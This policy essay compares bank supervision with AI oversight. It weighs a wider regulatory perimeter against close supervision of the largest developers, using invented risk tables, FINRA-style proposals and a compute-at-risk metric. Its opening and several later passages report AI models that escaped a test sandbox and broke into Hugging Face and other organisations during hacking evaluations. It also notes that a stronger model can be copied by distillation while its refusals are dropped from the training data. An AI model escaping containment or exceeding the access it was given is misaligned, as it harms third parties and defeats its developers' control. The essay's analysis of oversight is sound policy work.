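In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. About 700 agents, copies of the models that carry out tasks on their own, took part. They downloaded source code and other information, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) reports that they also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

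OpenAI was well inside the regulatory perimeter. The EU's duties had applied to it for almost a year, though the Commission could not enforce them for another three weeks. California's law was in force, but the New York and Illinois laws were not. OpenAI was running the evaluation itself, so the failure did not start with a contractor outside the law.

It is less clear that the law covered the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, took part, but an unreleased model did most of the work. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules may not cover the unreleased model, and in October she reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers thought the research exemption applied to testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable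 but future ones may not be. If an incident falls within the Act only when a model already on sale is involved, a company that tested only unreleased models could cause the same damage without having to report it.

It is also unclear whether California's reporting duty covers the incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out the definition of a critical safety incident, which New York copied from California. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident could still count if the model deceived OpenAI to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI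 had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking but not an escape from OpenAI's own controls, so lawyers could argue either side.

By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed that the company's models had reached the open internet during tests. OpenAI later accepted that it could have responded faster to early signals. An escape that had harmed nobody would probably not have counted as a serious incident under the EU's rules. It also does not seem to fit any of California's categories, so the authorities had no clear right to be told about it automatically. A resident examiner with access to OpenAI's internal records could have asked in June whether the sandbox was secure and why the tests were continuing.

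### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the tests went back to April and that one of the models was internal. The same laws applied to Anthropic as to OpenAI, with the same doubt about testing. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

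That cooperation had limits. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. This ambiguity makes it hard for a supervisor to insist on one.

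In November Virkkunen said that other companies, which she did not name, had also had incidents. She told journalists that the Commission had received reports but had no overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

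### Why the known incidents are a poor sample

The companies with the best-known incidents are also the most likely to disclose them. They have legal duties to report and security teams that look for incidents, and journalists follow them closely. In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, also detected the intrusion itself. A less capable victim might have missed it, and a small developer might not have kept the records needed to trace an attack to its model.

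Suppose covered and uncovered developers each had ten similar incidents in a year, and the public learned of eight at covered developers but only one at uncovered developers. Covered developers would seem to have eight times as many incidents despite having the same number. Nobody knows the real disclosure rates, so the small number of known incidents at uncovered developers is weak evidence that they are safe.

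Penalties could distort the count further. Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, warns that companies may hide problems if they expect a report to bring automatic punishment or a shutdown (Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). His concern applies mostly to systems that rely on self-reporting. Bank examiners depend on it less because they can read internal records, though at UBS and Citigroup those records also understated the danger.

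Two of the leading developers had serious failures in 2026 even though a law covered them. These incidents cannot show whether covered developers fail more often than others, or how many incidents the existing duties prevented.

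## Would covering more AI developers reduce catastrophic risk?

If the 2008 crisis was mainly a failure of the regulatory perimeter, legislators should extend AI laws before risk moves to activities the laws don't cover. The extended laws would cover smaller developers, companies that modify other developers' models, contractors that run dangerous tests, and open-weight releases. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

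If weak rules or supervision did more of the damage in 2008, covering more AI developers would achieve little by itself. Existing laws already covered OpenAI and Anthropic when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Extending those laws to 50 start-ups would not have let any official go in and stop the tests. Legislators who accept this explanation would first make sure that someone can examine the largest developers and stop them.

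Legislators could do both, but the two programmes compete for money and for the few officials who understand the technology, so it matters which would reduce risk more.

### Five large developers and fifty small ones

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that each of 5 large developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of 50 small developers has a 0.02% chance. Adding the risks gives 5% for the large developers and 1% for the small ones. (The chance of at least one catastrophe is slightly below the 6% total, at about 5.8%, because two could happen in the same year.)

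Halving the large developers' risk lowers total risk by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the small developers. The table shows the same comparison for cases where the small developers are more dangerous.

| Yearly risk at each small developer | Combined risk of all 50 | Points removed by halving the large developers' risk | Points removed by halving the small developers' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
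| 0.02% | 1% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2.5 | 5 |

If each small developer poses a 0.1% risk, a tenth of the risk from a large one, covering the small developers would reduce risk as much as focusing on the large ones, because there are ten times as many small developers. Above 0.1%, covering the small developers would reduce risk more. Focusing on the large ones therefore makes sense only if they account for most of the risk. That is plausible while few companies can train the most capable models, but less plausible as the methods spread.

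Legal coverage might not halve a developer's risk, though. Suppose a duty to publish a safety framework cuts a small developer's risk by 5%. Covering all 50 small developers would then do as much good as halving the risk at the top five only if each small developer's risk were 1%, the same as a large developer's.

Strict treatment of the large developers could also push risk towards the small ones. If the small developers' average risk rose from 0.02% to 0.07%, perhaps because researchers and customers moved to them, their combined risk would rise by 2.5 percentage points, cancelling the gain from halving the large developers' risk. A wider perimeter may therefore be worth having even if small developers are fairly safe today.

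### Forty examiners

Suppose the supervisor has 40 examiners, about as many people as the EU AI Office has working on the most advanced models. Assume that 8 examiners can halve a developer's risk and that a smaller team reduces it in proportion to its size.

| Where the 40 examiners work | Examiners per developer | Points removed if each small developer's risk is 0.02% | Points removed if it is 0.2% |
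|---|---|---|---|
| At the 5 large developers | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Spread evenly over all 55 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Even at 0.2%, where halving the small developers' risk looked twice as good, spreading the examiners out removes far less risk than concentrating them on the large developers. With a fixed staff, the benefit of each visit depends on the risk at the developer visited, and a large developer is still five times as dangerous as a small one.

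This result depends on the assumption that a little scrutiny reduces risk only a little. If a single examiner could cut a developer's risk by 30%, the supervisor could send one to each large developer and one to each of 35 small ones. That would remove 1.7 points of risk under the lower estimate of small-developer risk and 3.6 under the higher one, so spreading the staff would reduce risk more than concentrating them in the second case. But there is reason to doubt that one examiner could do so much, because savings institutions took more risk after the move to Dallas, when very few examiners were left.

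Some duties need very few examiners. One official could keep a register of all 55 developers, read their short incident reports, and send examiners wherever the reports looked worrying. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends a similar division, with lighter duties for most developers and close oversight for those at the frontier, perhaps by officials who work permanently in the companies' offices.

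### Ways around the threshold

Goodhart's boundary problem predicts that some developers will try to do the same work where the law does not apply. The simplest way is to stop training just below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that even measuring the computation is hard. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate some of its training data. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts the operations used to generate the data.

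A training threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it used more computation per question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a bill that California's governor had just vetoed.

One proposal is to regulate AI developers according to their spending, for instance any that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company might split itself into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, but this would be easy to spot with only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and banking law already treats firms under common control as one. A spending threshold would still miss a developer that builds something dangerous cheaply.

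One way to do that is to copy a stronger model by asking it a great many questions and training a new model on the answers. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of answers would take 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 2% of the EU threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on answers from its own larger one. The copy may be weaker than the original, but its developer can leave the original's refusals to help with dangerous requests out of the training data.

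A lower threshold might bring a company that copies a stronger model under the law. But a supervisor could also ask the stronger model's developer what it does to prevent copying, since that developer controls who may use the model and can look for customers who are collecting answers in bulk. Bank regulators could similarly have limited conduits through the banks that guaranteed them. A supervisor could also reach contractors through the developer, which chooses them and can insist on safe conditions for a test.

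### Foreign developers and open models

Developers moving abroad is a harder problem to deal with. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes banning American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until it has passed American tests. Thomas expects this to work better for business customers than for individuals, who can get around a block. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, thinks that common minimum standards in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to discourage developers from looking for the weakest regulator.

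Controlling sales does not protect a country from a model that escapes from a foreign laboratory, or from a weapon that someone builds with it elsewhere. Spain could count its rule on conduits as a success even if German banks took on the business, but a country that drives dangerous AI research abroad achieves much less, because the research could still harm it.

Open-weight models create a gap that no supervisor can close after release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside. Thomas suggests a register of approved open models, which the government would test at public expense. Companies that used them would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This would help with hospitals and banks, but a criminal who downloads a model will ignore the requirement.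 The last reliable opportunity to act is before the developer publishes the weights, so the law has to cover the developer by then.

If open models acquire the leading developers' most dangerous abilities nine months later, perfect supervision of those developers would keep the abilities from the public for only nine months. The delay would still be useful if officials used it to learn what the models could do and defenders used it to fix vulnerable software. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models well behind the frontier, but they recommend huge investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

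This problem mainly concerns misuse, where the danger grows with the number of people who have access. Wider coverage therefore helps more against misuse than closer supervision of the leading companies does. Closer supervision is more useful against loss of control, because a model with a new ability to evade its developers will probably appear first at one of the companies with the most advanced models.

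### A supervisor for the largest developers

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes something close to bank supervision. A law would forbid companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accepted supervision. Officials could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they would mainly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious dangers, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

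This would let officials see models that a company was using internally or testing before release, which covering more developers would not do. Wills also argues that supervision suits a field in which nobody yet knows what detailed rules should contain. He accepts that poorly paid officials may defer to the industry, that their powers may spread to less serious problems, and that hackers may target the secrets they hold.

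In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article on which his post draws, Wills would allow supervision only where nothing else would work, where the goal justifies giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. There is a good case that frontier AI meets the first two conditions. Citigroup and Credit Suisse give reason to doubt the third, because their supervisors had access and powers and still failed to keep these very large firms from collapsing or needing rescue.

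Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal complements this one. They deliberately leave open how strict regulation should be, but they want it to apply to the whole company rather than to each model. A company can create danger by guarding a research secret carelessly, failing to vet a new employee or combining two models that are safe separately. Under their approach, a developer would report regularly on dangerous abilities in any system it was training, storing or using, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. A company-wide law can still fail to cover a dangerous activity, as the OTS's narrow powers over AIG showed, so the law would have to mention testing and internal use explicitly.

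A more intensive version would assign a permanent team of examiners to each large developer, to follow it all year instead of examining it before a release. The team would receive frequent reports and automated data, and could investigate without notice. American authorities oversee the largest banks and nuclear power plants in roughly this way. Assigning 15 examiners to each of ten developers would require 150 people, almost four times the staff of the EU unit.

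A permanent team has a better chance than an annual inspection of catching a problem like OpenAI's. Engineers there saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July, according to a United Nations panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. An annual inspection could easily have fallen outside those two months. But officials who spend years with one company may come to see things its way, as some did at Citigroup, and may not hear what their colleagues have found elsewhere. The supervisor would have to rotate its staff and compare the same practice across several developers. The Swiss supervisor did not make such a comparison when Credit Suisse was cutting its subprime exposure and UBS was adding to its own.

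### A FINRA for AI

Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about a private body that would regulate the AI industry under government oversight. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers under the SEC. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from the industry. Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of its AI laboratory, had endorsed the idea.

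The main argument for covering more AI developers is about competition. A company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors, as a summary of Thomas's original proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, explains. A rule that also binds its rivals removes that disadvantage. Citigroup's chief executive seems to have wanted such a rule for buyout lending in 2007.

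Thomas would make membership compulsory for anyone with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. A government agency would set the threshold, because existing members might otherwise move it to suit themselves. The agency could also add companies that had clearly organised themselves to avoid the rules. Examiners would check a model from the choice of training data onwards. Even models that a company used only internally would have to pass safety tests. Using money from a charge on companies that sell computing power, the body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, far more than a government agency can.

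Compulsory membership would avoid the main weakness of the SEC's programme for investment banks, which was that firms could leave. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board to limit the industry's influence. The government agency could also write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one. Steele (2026) is more sceptical, and in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* he argues from the history of financial crises that such bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight.

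The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has the opposite worry, that a private body would gradually become a federal regulator in all but name. American stock exchanges had wide freedom to govern themselves after 1934, but self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over their rules. The Cato Institute concedes that some of this added power was justified.

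A private AI body would also raise a constitutional problem that could limit its power to stop a dangerous test. Congress cannot give coercive power to a private body without government supervision. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The same reasoning might prevent an AI body from excluding a developer quickly. Waiting for government review would protect the developer's rights but give up some of the speed that makes a private body attractive. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a law professor's paper on the same problem.

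The Cato Institute would instead create several private bodies, each with one speciality. One might evaluate models for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, would set common thresholds and minimum standards. Government agencies would make, or have to approve, the decisions that could keep a developer out of the market.

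Splitting oversight among specialist bodies would bring in expertise that a general regulator might lack. But the OpenAI incident involved both hacking and a failure of control, so a body responsible for one might have left the incident to the body responsible for the other. Citigroup's supervisors divided their work by legal entity, and none of them added up the bank's total exposure. The Cato Institute also recognises that developers might look for the most lenient body, as AIG was able to choose the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

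### Who could stop a test

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Unlike supervisors, the evaluators have no enforcement powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise two other objections to the comparison: a bank cannot stop paying its supervisor, and a supervisor has known steps to follow, from a question to a warning to an order.

The researchers propose instead a team inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund. The team could stop very large training runs, releases above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. Laboratories could begin by signing contracts, much as New York's banks once supervised one another through their clearing house. But a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, so the arrangement would eventually need a law. Three of the researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions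 of this kind, which gives them a stake in the idea.

Anthropic's draft bill would give officials much less discretion. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which draws on Politico's reporting, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt. Anthropic called the bill sensible and in line with policies it had advocated since June.

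A high standard of proof protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it would have been hard to meet at OpenAI in June 2026, when the visible problem was some unauthorised internet traffic. A supervisor needs to be able to act on less evidence, for instance by making a company disconnect a test until it can explain what is happening. Since a short pause like this would delay the company by a few days, while a ban on a finished product could cost it billions, the law could require much less evidence for the pause.

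Other proposals in Congress differ widely in how many companies they would cover. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for audits before developers release models that could cause catastrophic harm. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and require every AI company to obtain a public charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new authority. Her framework does not define an AI company. If the definition were broad, the new authority could spend its first years processing applications from firms that pose no catastrophic risk.

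Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the chances of a federal AI law. But the scope and timing of any legislation are uncertain under a Republican president, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### An early warning system based on bank capital

Supervising companies one at a time can miss dangers that build up in several of them at once. Mehta therefore proposes a system in which a coordinator would collect reports from all the leading AI laboratories and send each one to specialists who could respond. If the same trick defeated the safeguards of two companies' models, the coordinator would see the pattern before either company did, a view across companies that no American agency had of the financial system before 2008.

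The second part of the proposal imitates risk-weighted capital. Mehta calculates a model's "effective compute-at-risk" as C × A × R. C is the model's effective training computation. On scales from 0 to 1, A measures how freely the model can act, and R measures how many users and other systems it can reach. A model with a higher result would need more testing, tighter restrictions or a slower release.

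Suppose, with invented values, that a model has a C of 2 × 10^26, an A of 1 and, because it is in a sandbox, an R of only 0.01. Its score is 2 × 10^24. If the model gets out and R rises to 0.5, the score rises 50-fold to 10^26. Before the escape, the model would have counted as fairly safe because everyone assumed the sandbox would hold. Super-senior tranches similarly had low risk weights because everyone assumed the slices beneath them would absorb the losses.

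Mehta anticipates part of this problem. Capable models would have a minimum value for R, and the coordinator would recalculate the score when a model's reach changed. But someone has to notice the change first, and OpenAI took about two months to do so.

Another of the proposed measures counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing by a fully independent outsider would count as 200 with only ordinary access and as 1,000 with full access to the model's internals. That would reward companies for giving outsiders fuller access. It would not measure whether the testers found anything, and Mehta warns that companies will try to improve all of these scores without reducing the risk. Nobody has tried the proposed system yet.

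### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Stricter rules would have helped in more of the 2008 cases than a wider perimeter would have, and the most useful rules, such as a leverage cap, relied on figures in firms' accounts. AI has no agreed measure equivalent to capital. An accountant can check whether a bank's assets exceed its debts, but Mehta notes that there is no equivalent check for a model's capabilities. So AI regulators would have to rely more on supervisors' judgement, which Tarullo considers unreliable even in banking.

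They could still write some simple rules, such as a ban on testing a model's hacking skills on computers with any route to the open internet. Enforcing that ban would not require anyone to measure how dangerous the model was. An inspector would have to check the connection, because OpenAI also believed it had isolated its models, but that is easier than judging a model's intentions.

Governments could also limit the damage from a failing bank by lending to it or by closing it before its losses grew. Lending would not help if a model had copied itself to computers around the world or someone had released an engineered virus, and supervisors who acted late could prevent much less of the harm. The power to stop a developer early therefore matters more in AI than it did in banking, as does bringing a developer under the law before it publishes a dangerous model.

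Bank failures are frequent enough for researchers to count the losses and compare supervisors. An AI supervisor may have no catastrophes to learn from until it is too late. In the example with five large developers, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe at any of them is about 60%, and it would rise to about 78% if supervision halved the risk. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that supervision was working. Escapes, break-ins and other near misses happen more often, so officials would learn more from counting them. This is a good reason to make small developers report incidents even if examiners never visit them.

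Small firms may also pose a greater risk in AI than they did in finance. The subprime lenders that went bankrupt in early 2007 did not bring down the financial system by themselves. But one small AI developer, or one user of an open model, might be enough to cause a catastrophe if a modest model could give real help in starting a pandemic. This possibility makes a wider perimeter more valuable for AI than the 2008 cases suggest.

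Even so, examiners may not need to visit every small developer. Suppose that one of the 50 in the example has a 5% risk, as much as all the large developers together, while the other 49 stay at 0.02%. The average small-developer risk is then about 0.12%, just above the point where the answer changed. Halving the risk at that one company would remove 2.5 percentage points, while halving it at the other 49 would remove less than 0.5 combined. The supervisor would gain most from being able to find that company and scrutinize it as closely as the largest ones, whatever its revenue or computation. The European Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold, but it first has to learn that the model exists.
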